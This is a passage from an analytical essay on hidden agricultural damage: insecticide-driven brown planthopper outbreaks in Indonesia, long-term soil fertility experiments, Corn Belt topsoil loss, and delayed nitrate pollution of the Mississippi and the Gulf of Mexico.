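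Some insecticides may also make planthoppers more fertile. In *Pesticide-induced resurgence in brown planthoppers*, Gao, Su and colleagues attribute resurgence to insecticide's effect on genes that raise the insect's output of a hormone and the fertility of females. An insecticide that works this way could cause an outbreak even if it harmed no spiders.

### Resistant rice fails in turn

*Resurrecting the ghost of green revolutions past* (Bottrell and Schoenly, 2012) notes that the brown planthopper had erupted periodically in tropical Asia before the 1960s. But two standard texts on Asian rice pests from that decade did not include a picture of it. Indonesia's losses rose sharply in 1975, after the government began subsidizing insecticides directly. President Suharto warned in Presidential Instruction No. 10 of 1976 that the outbreak could cause the country to miss that year's rice target.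 The government sprayed large areas from the air, and in 1977 planthoppers destroyed over a million tonnes of rice, enough to feed 2.5 million people. In *The brown planthopper problem*, Dyck and Thomas gave an early estimate of US$100 million for Indonesia's losses. Kenmore later estimated the losses for the late 1970s at nearly US$1 billion.

The government also distributed IR26, a rice variety with a gene that made it distasteful to planthoppers. A few planthoppers could feed on it anyway, and within three seasons their descendants had spread through most of East and Central Java. From 1980, farmers switched to IR36, which had a different resistance gene, and then to Krueng Aceh and Cisadane, two Indonesian varieties with the same gene as IR36. For almost four years the planthopper did little damage, so the policy seemed to be working, and insecticide subsidies kept growing.

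Then Krueng Aceh and Cisadane failed, and planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice in two seasons in 1985 and 1986. Thorburn seems to be mistaken in saying that these varieties were based on a newer one, IR64. Kenmore describes IR64 as their replacement, and Thorburn himself says that Indonesian breeders had used IR36.

Spraying probably made the resistant varieties fail sooner. In an unsprayed field, predators would probably eat the few planthoppers able to feed on a new variety before they could multiply. In a Philippine study from 1979, planthoppers were 270 times as dense on ordinary rice as on rice with the IR36 gene. By 1986, in heavily sprayed areas, the ratio was only 2. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the studies covered different places and planthoppers were far less dense in the later one, but the drop is very large. Spraying could also do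 harm while a variety was still resistant. Reissig, Heinrichs and Valencia (1982), in *Insecticide-induced resurgence of the brown planthopper*, sprayed a susceptible, a moderately resistant and a resistant variety with an insecticide known to cause outbreaks. Planthoppers became more numerous on all three than in unsprayed plots, though not equally.

Spraying therefore makes a resistance gene less effective over time. Breeders could restore resistance with a new variety, but each one also gave the government a reason to delay changing its insecticide policy.

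### The 1986 ban

Officials understated the damage. Pest observers sent their figures up through the district and the province, and at each level someone reduced them to avoid embarrassing a superior. According to a story popular among supporters of the later reforms, the truth came out only when farmers in Suharto's home village complained to his brother. The national planning agency then investigated, and in October 1986 scientists took matchboxes of insects and spiders to the president's office to explain the problem.

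On 5 November Suharto signed Presidential Instruction No. 3 of 1986, which banned 57 insecticide products for use on rice, though not on other crops. One reason it gave was resurgence, which it defined as an increase in pests after spraying, mainly because the spray kills their natural enemies. Rice farmers could still use ten products, but only when other methods had failed. The instruction also ordered farmers to plant at the same time as their neighbours, rotate crops and varieties, and grow resistant rice. This combination of methods is called integrated pest management. The instruction also called for more pest observers, and their number more than doubled. The government then phased out the insecticide subsidy over two years.

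Farmers cut their spraying from more than four times a season to fewer than two and a half. By about 1990, Indonesia's pesticide production had fallen by over 50%, while its rice output had grown by more than 12%. The area with planthoppers shrank steadily. The rise in rice output also had other causes, but there was no sign that farmers had needed the extra insecticide.

The harm was easier to notice than Punjab's because infested rice turns brown and dies before harvest, and the government was trying to raise rice production. The stated purpose of Suharto's instruction was to preserve self-sufficiency in rice. Farmers who stopped spraying saved money for themselves and the treasury without losing rice, whereas a Punjab farmer who gives up rice loses income. The main losers in Indonesia were pesticide companies and the officials who worked with them, and Suharto had the power to overrule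 both. The planthopper's predators can also recover much faster than an aquifer refills.

Even so, the government took about eleven years to act after the losses of 1975. It could have learned the main facts sooner by leaving some fields unsprayed and comparing them with sprayed fields nearby. For example, once planthoppers could feed on Cisadane, farmers in Central Java who applied common insecticides to it harvested 10 to 20% less than farmers who did not.

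### How much of the recovery was due to the ban?

The ban came with several other measures, including a switch to IR64, a rice variety with a new resistance gene. That switch probably explains part of the immediate improvement. But farmers later returned to Cisadane, even though planthoppers had evolved to feed on it. Cisadane's share of Central Java's rice area fell from 48% in 1985 to 27% in 1987, then rose above 60% by 1991. If IR64 alone had controlled the planthopper, replacing it with Cisadane should have brought the outbreaks back.

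Kenmore also compared Indonesia with countries that had not restricted insecticides in the same way. Thailand had the largest planthopper outbreak in its history in 1989–90, and Vietnam and Malaysia had large ones in 1990. This makes it less likely that good weather across the region explains Indonesia's recovery. But by his own figures, the Philippines used about as much insecticide as Indonesia on a rice crop less than a quarter the size, yet planthoppers infested no more than 1,000 hectares there in any year from 1979 to 1990. Heavy spraying evidently raises the risk of an outbreak but does not always cause one.

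In 1990 a different insect, the white stemborer, damaged 13,000 hectares in West Java. Elizabeth Pisani reported that ministers were reconsidering the ban, though the agriculture minister said he was still committed to the new approach. Officials kept the ban and organized villagers and schoolchildren to pick the insect's eggs off the plants by hand. The following wet season, stemborers damaged fewer than 1,000 hectares. Farmers discovered that the moths emerge after the first heavy rain and die within a week if they find no young rice. Farmers who planted their seedbeds after the moths had flown kept infestation below 5%, compared with 25% in neighbouring areas.

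The farmers learned to run such experiments in field schools, which began in 1989, so the schools can't explain the first fall in planthoppers. An earlier government training program had spent US$4.2 million in seven months but reached less than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it was meant for, and most of those it reached never entered a rice field during the course. Each field school met in a rice field every week for about twelve weeks. Some 25 farmers counted pests and predators, drew what they found, and decided together what to do. Many schools kept two plots, one sprayed according to the official guidelines and one managed as the group decided.

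Kenmore reports that farmers sprayed about 2.2 times a season before attending a school and 0.8 times afterwards, and that their profits rose by about US$18 each. Other studies that Thorburn cites found that trained farmers had slightly higher yields and less variable returns. A survey in Sri Lanka during the 1989–90 outbreak found that farmers with similar training had sprayed 0.6 times and harvested 4.7 tonnes per hectare, while the others had sprayed 1.6 times and harvested 3.5 tonnes.

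These comparisons probably overstate the gain in yield, because more capable or more curious farmers may have been more likely to attend the schools. In a Philippine survey that Kenmore cites, the best third of farmers harvested over a tonne per hectare more than the rest, so a difference in skill alone could produce a gap as large as Sri Lanka's. Kenmore also worked for the organization that helped run the Indonesian schools. The evidence that trained farmers sprayed less is stronger, since the Indonesian figures compare the same farmers before and after training. Spraying less probably did not reduce their harvests.

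### The relapse

By 1999, when the national programme ended, over a million farmers had attended a field school. They were only about 2% of Indonesia's 44 million rice farmers and farm workers, and some of the schools had existed only on paper. The programme had lost its most powerful supporter when Suharto resigned in 1998. *The political economy of the Indonesian integrated pest management program* lists strong national political support among the conditions the programme needed to work, and concludes that the programme collapsed when they were absent.

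The agriculture ministry then relaxed its controls on importing and selling pesticides. In a 2006 interview the minister argued that this was safe because field schools had taught farmers to use pesticides properly. Companies registered over 2,700 brands, and the value of pesticide imports rose from US$50 million in 2000 to nearly US$300 million in 2012. Dealers gave customers T-shirts and ran lotteries with televisions and pilgrimages to Mecca as prizes. Some also held their own one-day "field schools".

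Meanwhile the government set a new target of raising rice production by about 6% a year. It ran many more of what it called field schools, but each had only four two-hour sessions and mainly introduced farmers to particular techniques and products. The ministry counted the hectares these schools covered. The office that still ran the original field schools could fund only about 560 a year, partly because it struggled to prove that its work raised production. The government also promoted hybrid rice, which is especially vulnerable to planthoppers.

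Thorburn gives the official figures for the outbreaks that followed:

| Year | Hectares infested | Hectares destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24,152 | 608 |
| 2009 | 47,473 | 1,237 |
| 2010 | 137,768 | 4,602 |
| 2011 | 223,656 | 36,065 |
| 2012 | 30,174 | 242 |
| 2013 | 61,630 | 2,763 |

He believes losses in the worst areas approached or exceeded the 1985–86 losses. The official figures for 2010 and 2011 total only 15% of the area destroyed in 1985–86. Officials still disliked reporting bad news, so the true losses were probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. Outbreaks also returned elsewhere in tropical Asia, where insecticides had again become the main way to control rice insects, as Bottrell and Schoenly note.

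The outbreak's decline in 2012 is a reason not to blame insecticides alone, because there is no sign that farmers sprayed much less that year. By then the government had stopped promoting hybrids and begun distributing resistant varieties, and 2012 was fairly dry after two very wet years. Weather and varieties can evidently end an outbreak even while heavy spraying continues, as the resistant variety IR36 did in 1980.

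The government still knew why outbreaks happen. An agriculture ministry leaflet, *Pengendalian Wereng Batang Cokelat pada Padi* ("Controlling the brown planthopper in rice"), explains that unwise use of insecticides turned the planthopper from a secondary pest into a major one. But by 2012 companies were employing their own field workers, better paid than the government's, to recommend more spraying.

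## Soil under continuous cropping: what long-term field experiments found

Like Punjab's groundwater, soil can run down for decades while harvests keep growing, because farmers can make up for what it no longer supplies.

A cereal crop gets its nitrogen partly from fertilizer and partly from the soil's organic matter, the decaying remains of plants and microbes, which is a little over half carbon. Microbes break this material down and release nitrogen that roots can absorb. If the soil comes to release 25 kilos less nitrogen per hectare for each crop, and the crop absorbs 38% of the fertilizer nitrogen applied, an extra 66 kilos of fertilizer nitrogen per hectare will keep the harvest the same. If the farmer also switches to a better variety, the harvest grows. The only sign of the soil's decline is then a bigger fertilizer bill, which seems to be due to the new variety.

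Fertilizer can raise yields a great deal without restoring the soil, as on Borlaug's plots in the Bajío. At the University of Illinois, scientists had grown maize on one plot every year since 1876 without fertilizer or manure. When they began fertilizing part of it in 1955, the yield there rose by up to 140%, according to Khan, Mulvaney and colleagues (2007) in *The Myth of Nitrogen Fertilization for Soil Carbon Sequestration*. Fifty years later, the soil in that part held hardly any more carbon than before.

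Researchers can notice a change in the soil by keeping a plot's inputs the same. If the plot gets the same dose of fertilizer every year and its harvest falls, the soil, weather, pests or variety must have changed, and researchers can try to work out which.

### The rice trial at Los Baños

The International Rice Research Institute, which bred IR8, has grown rice on the same one-hectare field at Los Baños in the Philippines since 1963, usually three crops a year. *Reversal of Rice Yield Decline in a Long-Term Continuous Cropping Experiment* (Dobermann, Dawe and colleagues, 2000) describes the experiment. For most of the period from 1968 to 1991, researchers compared four nitrogen rates, from zero to 150 kilos per hectare in the dry season and from zero to 90 in the wet seasons. They grew six varieties at each rate, always including IR8 and regularly replacing the others with the best available.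 The soil rarely dried out.

The yield of the best variety fell by 1.6% a year in the dry season, 2.0% in the early wet season and 1.4% in the late wet season. The paper gives the cumulative declines as 44%, 58% and 38%, but it seems to have compounded the rates upwards instead of downwards. Done correctly, they come to about 31%, 37% and 28%, which fits the paper's own figures for annual production:

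| Nitrogen fertilizer | 1968–72 | 1978–82 | 1986–90 | 1992 and 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tonnes per hectare per year) | 15.6 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.0 |
| Highest rate (tonnes per hectare per year) | 20.3 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 19.2 |

In the late 1980s, the best-fertilized plots still produced about 4.6 tonnes per crop, slightly more than Indonesian farmers averaged after more than doubling their yields. Those farmers had started so far below what good seed and fertilizer could produce that their yields could rise a lot even if their soil was getting worse.

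### Tracing the decline to nitrogen

The researchers suspected nine causes of the yield decline, including weaker varieties, a changing climate, pests, root-feeding worms, and too much boron or too little zinc. From 1991 they changed several practices at once, and by 1993 the best dry-season yield was back to 9.4 tonnes per hectare, close to the 9.9 of 1971. With so many changes made together, it was hard to tell which had worked, but the recovery ruled out some of the suspected causes.

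To check whether weather explained the decline, researchers used two computer models to estimate from daily weather records how much the variety IR72 could have yielded with ample water and nitrogen. This potential yield showed no trend between 1968 and 1991, but actual yields at the highest nitrogen rate fell to between 60% and 70% of it. The varieties did not explain the decline either, since IR72 was grown both before and after the changes, and its dry-season yield rose from 6.4 to 8.6 tonnes.

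Boron in the irrigation water probably didn't cause the yield decline, because yields recovered with the same water. Zinc deficiency was also an unlikely cause. The researchers treated seedlings with zinc from 1981 to 1989 without stopping the decline, and first spread it on the field in 1994, after yields had recovered.

The researchers had less evidence for ruling out pests as a cause of the yield decline. During the recovery, they began spraying routinely against a fungal disease and stemborers, without the unsprayed comparison plots that Kenmore had used in his planthopper studies. They argue, plausibly, that the disease seldom causes much loss at yields as low as those of the late 1980s, but a few unsprayed plots would have settled the question.

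The evidence for nitrogen came largely from the plots that got no fertilizer. Between 1968 and 1972, their dry-season yield fell by about two tonnes, equivalent to 25 kilos less nitrogen from the soil per crop. Their dry-season yield did not recover when the fertilized plots recovered after 1991.

Unplanned breaks in cropping provided further evidence. In 1991 and 1993 the institute rebuilt its irrigation system, and in 1994 it ran short of seed, so in each of those years the field lay unplanted and at least partly dry from May to July. The unfertilized crops that followed took up about 15 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare and yielded 5.3 tonnes per hectare, compared with 4.0 in years without a dry spell. Air had entered the soil and helped microbes release nitrogen, but the effect was gone by the next dry season.

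The nitrogen was still in the soil, but the crop could not get enough of it. The amount of organic matter in the soil had not declined, so measuring that alone would not have revealed the problem. Compounds that accumulate in waterlogged soil may slow the release of nitrogen, but Dobermann and colleagues could not confirm this.

The researchers had been applying about two-thirds of the fertilizer at transplanting. They switched to spreading it over three or four doses to match the crop's needs. At the highest nitrogen rate, the share of the fertilizer that the dry-season crop absorbed rose from 38% to between 51% and 65%.

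They also estimated each change's contribution to the 2.25-tonne rise in IR72's dry-season yield. They took the rise in simulated potential yield, 1.20 tonnes, as the contribution of sunnier weather, and the difference in yield between the two highest nitrogen rates, 0.37 tonnes, as the contribution of extra fertilizer. They attributed the remaining 0.68 tonnes mainly to better timing, although it also includes any benefit from pest control. More than half of the recovery therefore came from sunnier weather, but some of that may have been a return to normal rather than good luck, because 1989–91 had been unusually dull.

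A shortage of nitrogen is a well-supported explanation for the decline, but why the soil supplied less remains uncertain. Dobermann and colleagues acknowledge that they corrected the decline without correcting its cause. The better-timed fertilizer again masked the soil's reduced nitrogen supply. A later review, *Steady agronomic and genetic interventions are essential for sustaining productivity in intensive rice cropping*, found that annual production stayed level over 50 years, but only because the researchers kept adjusting their methods and replacing varieties. Yields in the late wet season started to fall again.

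### Broadbalk and the Morrow Plots

At Rothamsted in England, scientists have sown winter wheat every year since 1843 on all or part of a field called Broadbalk. They compare wheat grown with farmyard manure, with different combinations of fertilizers, and with neither. Untreated wheat still yields about a tonne per hectare, much as it did early in the experiment, according to Rothamsted Research (2006). Wheat given manure yields about as much as wheat given a full set of fertilizers, including 144 kilos of nitrogen per hectare. When the scientists switched to a shorter-strawed variety in 1968, both yields doubled, to about 5 tonnes.

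The soils under those two treatments differ greatly. Rothamsted Research (2024) reports that manure, at 35 tonnes per hectare a year, has more than doubled the organic matter in the ploughed layer, while nitrogen fertilizer has raised it only a little. Yet according to Down To Earth, yields from 1950 to 2019 averaged 4.8 tonnes with manure and 4.9 with fertilizer, so anyone who judged the soils by their harvests would think they were equally good.

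Fertilizer cannot always fully make up for low soil organic matter. According to Rothamsted Research, only plots with extra organic matter from manure reach the highest yields on Hoosfield, a barley experiment at Rothamsted. But five years of manure raised yields almost as much as 160 years of it, so farmers can regain much of this benefit fairly quickly. Long-term manure use also causes heavy nitrate losses.

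The Illinois maize plot belongs to the Morrow Plots, a quarter of a hectare on the university campus where scientists compare maize grown every year with maize grown in rotation with other crops. Soil sampled in the experiment's 145th year had 32% more organic carbon under a rotation of maize, oats and alfalfa than under continuous maize, or about 31 tonnes more per hectare, according to CABBI's *Quantifying Soil Organic Matter Stock Distribution and Origin Following Over a Century* (2026). Alternating maize with soybeans, the common practice in the region, made no clear difference to soil carbon, nor did fertilizer or manure. Even after 145 years of continuous maize, most of the carbon still came from the prairie that farmers had ploughed up, so the crops have depended partly on organic matter the prairie left behind.

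### Does nitrogen fertilizer deplete soil carbon?

Nitrogen fertilizer could raise or lower soil carbon. Bigger crops leave more stalks and roots, which add carbon. But the nitrogen may also help microbes decompose those remains and older organic matter.

Khan and colleagues argued that the second effect predominates. They compared Morrow Plots soil from 1955 with soil from 2005, and estimated these changes in organic carbon in the top 46 centimetres:

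| Crops | No fertilizer (tonnes per hectare) | Fertilizer from 1955 (tonnes per hectare) | Manure until 1966, then heavy fertilizer (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize every year | +3.7 | −0.3 | −10.7 |
| Maize and oats, later maize and soybeans | −5.6 | −5.2 | −21.9 |
| Maize, oats and alfalfa | −11.4 | −4.8 | −23.2 |

The results are strong evidence that fertilizer does not reliably build up soil carbon. Under continuous maize, the plot in the middle column received an estimated 276 tonnes of carbon per hectare in crop remains over the period, compared with 81 tonnes on the unfertilized plot, yet ended with no more soil carbon than it had in 1955.

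These results are much weaker evidence that fertilizer depletes carbon. The largest losses occurred on plots where the scientists had stopped applying manure, and soil enriched by manure would be expected to lose carbon without it. On the other plots, the average loss was 3.4 tonnes with fertilizer and 4.4 without, and the only statistically significant loss there was on an unfertilized plot. Each combination also had only one plot, and Khan and colleagues had to estimate the density of the 1955 soil.

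Reid (2008) accepted in *Comment on "The Myth of Nitrogen Fertilization for Soil Carbon Sequestration"* that carbon had declined and that the extra crop remains had done less than hoped to prevent it, but disputed the link to fertilizer. Mulvaney, Khan and Ellsworth then extended their argument from carbon to nitrogen in *Synthetic Nitrogen Fertilizers Deplete Soil Nitrogen* (2009), and suggested that the loss of soil nitrogen had contributed to stagnating yields in Asia. Los Baños is a poor example of such a loss affecting yields, since its soil organic matter did not decline. Powlson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2010) replied in *Comments on 'Synthetic nitrogen fertilizers deplete soil nitrogen'* that soil in fertilized plots generally held more nitrogen than soil in unfertilized plots.

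The two sides were partly answering different questions. Comparing a plot with its own past shows whether its soil is losing carbon, but not whether fertilizer is the reason, because soil that was recently prairie loses carbon under almost any cropping. Isolating the effect of fertilizer requires a comparison with similar land that got none. Khan and colleagues object that unfertilized land is a poor standard, because its crops are so small that its soil becomes depleted. That is a good reason not to describe the difference between fertilized and unfertilized land as a build-up of carbon, but it doesn't show that fertilizer caused the loss.

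On Broadbalk, which had been cropped for centuries before 1843, plots given nitrogen and phosphorus held up to 28% more carbon than unfertilized ones, Agriland reports. Fertilizer probably leaves soil with slightly more carbon than it would otherwise have, but often not enough to prevent a decline. In Illinois, growing oats and alfalfa with the maize did far more to keep carbon in the soil.

### What fixed plots can detect, and what they cost

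Farm statistics combine the effects of soil, seed, fertilizer, weather and skill into one figure. Plots with fixed treatments can separate some of these, although a trend may take many years to distinguish from the effects of weather. An unfertilized plot gives the closest measure of what the soil supplies by itself. The measure is imperfect because unfertilized soil may change differently from fertilized soil, and the Los Baños trial had no suitable plots for checking this.

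Long-term experiments are expensive mainly because researchers must continue them for decades and keep records for purposes nobody can foresee. The Los Baños researchers did not store soil or plant samples until after 1983, so they could not test the soil from the start of the decline. Illinois has kept soil samples since 1904, which made Khan's study possible. But Andrew Margenot, a soil scientist there, was the first person since 1962 to sample the plots to a depth of three feet. He told Farm Progress that the university had underinvested in the plots.

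Keeping every practice fixed would also make the results less useful to farmers over time. Broadbalk's managers have had to control acidity, weeds and disease, and modern farmers could learn little from a trial of nineteenth-century wheat. But each change makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

The results may not apply elsewhere. The Los Baños researchers cropped the soil more intensively than most farmers do, hoping for an early warning of problems. Yield declines seem less common where farmers grow two rice crops a year, as they do on about 14 million hectares in Asia. The Morrow Plots are nearly level, so they provide little evidence about erosion on hills.

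### Topsoil in the Corn Belt

The Corn Belt grows three-quarters of America's maize, much of it on rolling land. In 2021 the geomorphologist Evan Thaler and colleagues estimated that about 35% of the region had lost its topsoil completely. They used satellite images to locate pale soil, which contains little carbon, and found it mostly on hilltops. Ploughing gradually moves soil downhill, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Nation's Corn Belt Has Lost a Third of Its Topsoil* explains. The US Department of Agriculture had estimated in 2019 that none of those fields had lost all their topsoil. Its surveyors may have missed the bare hilltops by sampling lower on the slopes, and national assessments leave out erosion caused by ploughing, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

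The 35% figure is uncertain. Satellites can measure soil colour only where the soil is bare, so *Remote Sensing Derived Topsoil and Agricultural Economic Losses, Midwestern USA* (Thaler, Larsen and Yu, 2020) used 28 sites with ploughed, bare fields, covering 210 square kilometres in all, and then extended the results to the whole region with elevation data. Farmers who plough less may have lost less soil. Andrea Basche, an agronomist at the University of Nebraska, told Smithsonian magazine that the estimate may be a little high and that researchers should check it on the ground. Thaler thinks it is probably too low. Another soil scientist, Hannah Birgé, noted that the images show a single moment, so much of the erosion could date from before the 1950s. The Agriculture Department's estimate of zero concerned only complete loss, so it would be compatible with serious thinning.

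Thaler's team estimated that losing topsoil reduces maize and soybean yields by about 6%, a loss worth nearly US$3 billion a year. If all of that loss falls on the 35% of land without topsoil, yields there are about 17% lower as a result. Regional yields have risen by much more than that, which hides the damage. The estimate also implies that farmers can still grow maize, though less of it, after the topsoil has gone.

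### The claim of 60 harvests

In 2014 Maria-Helena Semedo, a senior official at the FAO, told a forum that all the world's topsoil could be gone within 60 years, as Arsenault reported in *Only 60 Years of Farming Left If Soil Degradation Continues*. Others turned this into a warning that the world had 60 harvests left. Our World in Data's *Do we only have 60 harvests left?* (2021) found no evidence for the figure.

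Evans, Quinton and colleagues (2020), in *Soil lifespans and how they can be extended by land use and management change*, made the first broad estimate, using erosion measurements from 255 sites. They defined a soil's lifespan as the time it would take to lose 30 centimetres:

lifespan in years = 300 mm ÷ (erosion − formation, in mm a year)

The topsoil would have to lose a net 5 millimetres a year to disappear in 60 years. Conventionally farmed soils that were getting thinner had a median lifespan of 491 years, which means a loss of about 0.6 millimetres a year. About 16% of conventionally farmed soils had less than a century left, and about 7% were getting thicker. Our World in Data also states that half would last over 1,000 years, but this is hard to reconcile with the median.

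These percentages describe the study sites, not the world's farmland. Researchers tend to measure erosion where it is severe, which would make the typical lifespan look too short, but small plots can miss gullies and soil moved by ploughing. The calculation also assumes a constant erosion rate. Even so, nothing in the data suggests that the whole world will run out of topsoil at once, and the Corn Belt hilltops suggest that losing it does not end farming.

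The warning was right that erosion is a serious problem, and 16% with less than a century left is bad enough. But it applied something like the worst rates to all soils, much as the forecast for Punjab's aquifer exaggerated a real decline. Our World in Data argues that such claims breed apathy, which is plausible, though it gives no direct evidence. It also objects, with better support, that campaigners have used the figure to promote organic farming, when erosion depends largely on slope, ploughing and how long the ground lies bare. Farmers can reduce erosion by sowing a cover crop between harvests or by ploughing less, though reduced ploughing often requires more herbicide. In the lifespan data, no plot with cover crops had less than a century left.

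## Nitrogen fertilizer: nitrate that arrives decades later

Unlike soil erosion, which mainly harms whoever farms the land later, nitrogen that escapes from a field harms people elsewhere, sometimes more than a thousand kilometres away, and it can take years to reach them. In the Corn Belt it escapes mostly as nitrate, which dissolves easily in water. Rain washes the nitrate into rivers that supply drinking water, and the Mississippi carries it on to the Gulf of Mexico, where it feeds algae. When the algae decay, they use up the oxygen that fish and shrimp need.

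### What the harvest leaves behind

A field's nitrogen surplus is the nitrogen that enters it in a year minus the nitrogen that the crop takes up. The inputs are fertilizer, manure, nitrogen deposited from the air, and nitrogen that soybeans and other legumes capture from the air, as Carleton and Sabo (2025) define it in *Accounting for legacy nitrogen stores does not improve the accuracy*. For one hectare of maize without manure, an illustrative budget might be:

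| Item | Nitrogen (kilos per hectare) |
|---|---|
| Fertilizer | +180 |
| Deposited from the air | +10 |
| Removed in the grain | −130 |
| Surplus | 60 |

Microbes in wet soil turn some of the surplus into gas, some joins the soil's organic matter, and water carries the rest away. Suppose 30 kilos of nitrogen per hectare leave in 300 millimetres of drainage. That is 3 million litres of water per hectare, so each litre contains 10 milligrams of nitrogen, the US limit for nitrate in drinking water. The loss equals only a sixth of the nitrogen in the fertilizer, and the harvest may be excellent.

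Some surplus is hard to avoid, because farmers choose a dose before they know the weather. It makes sense for them to err upwards, since they lose less by buying extra fertilizer than by harvesting less grain.

*Long-Term Mississippi River Trends Expose Shifts in the River Load Response* (Stackpoole, Sabo and colleagues, 2021) estimates that fertilizer supplied 35% of the nitrogen for the whole Mississippi basin between 1950 and 2017, legumes 29%, manure 25% and the air 10%. Sewage supplied less than 1%, although it goes straight into rivers. The paper puts the average surplus at 13.6 kilos per hectare a year, counting all the land in the basin. Surpluses are evidently hard to measure over such a large area. An earlier estimate, for 1990 to 2014, was more than four times as high, partly because it assumed more fertilizer and more nitrogen from legumes.

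### Where the surplus goes

Nitrate reaches rivers fastest through tile drains, perforated pipes that farmers bury under wet fields to carry water to a ditch. Nitrate that sinks past the drains into groundwater may take decades to reach a stream.

Nitrogen can also stay in the soil. Kimberly Van Meter's thesis, *The Nitrogen Legacy* (2016), analysed soil records from 206 sites in the Mississippi basin between 1957 and 2010, and found that cropland had gained 25 to 70 kilos of nitrogen per hectare a year. According to the University of Waterloo, in many places the gain was 25 to 100 centimetres below the surface, so sampling only the ploughed layer would have missed it. This casts doubt on Mulvaney, Khan and Ellsworth's argument that fertilizer depletes soil nitrogen, though a gain over time doesn't show how much nitrogen the same soil would contain without fertilizer.

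Researchers call these accumulated stores legacy nitrogen. Like Punjab's groundwater, legacy nitrogen is a stock, but the harm comes from filling it rather than draining it. A large stock can keep polluting rivers after farmers have reduced their nitrogen surplus.

### How old is the nitrogen in the Mississippi?

Van Meter, Van Cappellen and Basu (2018), in *Legacy nitrogen may prevent achievement of water quality goals*, estimated how long that pollution would last. They used a computer model called ELEMeNT and about two centuries of farming data. The model adds each year's surplus to the soil's organic matter, from which microbes gradually release nitrate. The nitrate travels to the river along many underground paths, some taking a year or less and others several decades. The model adds up what arrives each year to calculate the river's load, the total weight of nitrogen it carries, and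 the researchers adjusted the model to match measured loads.

In the thesis version, about 85% of the Mississippi's yearly nitrogen load had entered the land in earlier years. In *Two centuries of nitrogen dynamics*, a paper based on the same work, about 55% of the load was more than ten years old.

The 2018 paper's main result was that even if farmers stopped adding nitrogen altogether, the load would take 30 years to fall by 60%, the reduction other scientists had estimated the Gulf needed. Van Meter told Fondriest, for *The Long Shadow of Nitrogen Legacies in the Gulf of Mexico* (2018), that the Gulf might need at least another five years to respond, because its sediments also store nutrients. Even if farmers had stopped in 2018, the Gulf would not have recovered until about 2053, 18 years after the official deadline of 2035.

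Ballard, Michalak and colleagues (2019) objected that the data could not support such a precise conclusion. In the ELEMeNT model, all surplus nitrogen passes through organic matter, although heavy rain can wash fresh fertilizer straight into tile drains. They also tried to reproduce the river's loads from 1955 to 2014 with a simple formula that used only rainfall and the total surplus over the preceding years. The formula worked at least as well as ELEMeNT with any number of years of surplus from 4 to 28. The best version used eight years of surplus and two of rainfall, and explained 72% of the variation in the load, compared with 67% for ELEMeNT.

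So many answers fit because the surplus has mostly risen or stayed level. Suppose every field had a surplus of 60 kilos a year for forty years. A river fed by last year's nitrogen and a river fed by nitrogen from twenty years ago would carry the same load, and we could tell them apart only after a large cut in the surplus. The Mississippi basin has not had one. Its net nitrogen inputs from human activity grew from 23.2 kilos per hectare in 1987 to 31.4 in 2012, according to estimates that Ballard and colleagues quote.

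Van Meter's team replied in *Response to Comment on "Legacy nitrogen may prevent achievement of water quality goals"* (2019) that the simple formula neglects how watersheds work and that several lines of evidence point to lags of decades. Some of that evidence is in the thesis. In 16 watersheds in southern Ontario, changes in nitrate followed changes in surplus by 15 to 33 years. ELEMeNT also predicted the delay in a small Iowa watershed where people had turned 41% of the area from crops back into prairie. The Iowa watershed is a better test than the Mississippi because inputs there did fall, but it is only one watershed of ten square kilometres.

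Later studies of larger areas suggest shorter delays. Stackpoole and colleagues found that surpluses from 2, 4, 9 and 11 years earlier best explained the Mississippi's nitrogen loads, although their records were too short to test lags beyond 25 years. Carleton and Sabo fitted six models to nitrate records from 254 river sites. The simplest model, which included no stored nitrogen, gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity at 60% of the sites. They cautioned that delays of up to about ten years would be hard to detect with this method, because surpluses change so little from year to year.

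A delay of several years therefore seems likely across much of the basin, and thirty years is possible but not established. In August 2026 the US Geological Survey estimated that 48% of the nitrogen in American streams came from "lagged" sources on the land (IPM Newsroom, *Excess nutrients can lie dormant in soil for years before polluting rivers*). But "lagged" included any nitrogen that took longer than one season to reach a stream, so the estimate doesn't show how much is decades old.

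### How algae remove oxygen from the Gulf

Nitrogen and phosphorus fertilize algae in the Gulf's surface water much as they fertilize maize. When the algae die, they sink, and the bacteria that decompose them consume oxygen. In summer the warm, fresh river water floats on the heavier salt water and keeps oxygen from mixing down to replace what the bacteria use. Scientists call water hypoxic when it contains less than 2 milligrams of oxygen per litre. Fish and shrimp swim away if they can, and many animals that can't leave die. The hypoxic zone forms in late spring and breaks up in autumn.

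Low oxygen began to appear about 55 years ago, as farming intensified in the Midwest, according to NGI's *2026 'Dead Zone' is Smaller Than Average Following Tropical Storm Bertha* (2026). Scientists have mapped the low-oxygen zone by ship almost every summer since 1985. The 2025 figure below is from Agri-Pulse, and the others are from NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency.

| Low-oxygen zone | Square miles | Square kilometres |
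|---|---|---|
| Largest on record (2017) | 8,776 | 22,700 |
| Average of 39 earlier surveys | 5,223 | 13,500 |
| Measured in 2025 | 4,402 | 11,400 |
| Forecast for 2026 | 7,027 | 18,200 |
| Measured in July 2026 | 1,332 | 3,400 |
| Five-year average to 2026 | 3,745 | 9,700 |
| Goal for the five-year average by 2035 | 1,900 | 5,000 |

The 2026 zone was one of the smallest ever measured, but mainly for reasons unrelated to farming. Tropical Storm Bertha had stirred oxygen down to the seabed just before the survey ship sailed, and the river had carried less water than usual since the May forecast. This one survey lowered the five-year average from 4,755 to 3,745 square miles. If the forecast had been right, the average would have risen to about 4,900. Unusual weather in a single summer can therefore move the five-year average by a fifth.

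### A postponed goal and a target met

A task force of federal agencies, tribes and twelve states adopted the goal for the Gulf in 2001, with a deadline of 2015. In 2015, it kept the goal, moved the deadline to 2035, and added an interim target of a 20% reduction in nitrogen and phosphorus loads by 2025. The target for 2035 is a 45% reduction, according to slides from the task force's April 2026 meeting (EPA, 2026).

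In June 2026, EPA's *Task Force Reports Progress Toward Pollution Reduction Goals for Gulf of America* announced that nitrogen was 28% below the baseline, the 1980 to 1996 average, and phosphorus was 13% above it. Either nutrient can limit how much algae grows, so the increase in phosphorus may offset part of the benefit to the zone from less nitrogen.

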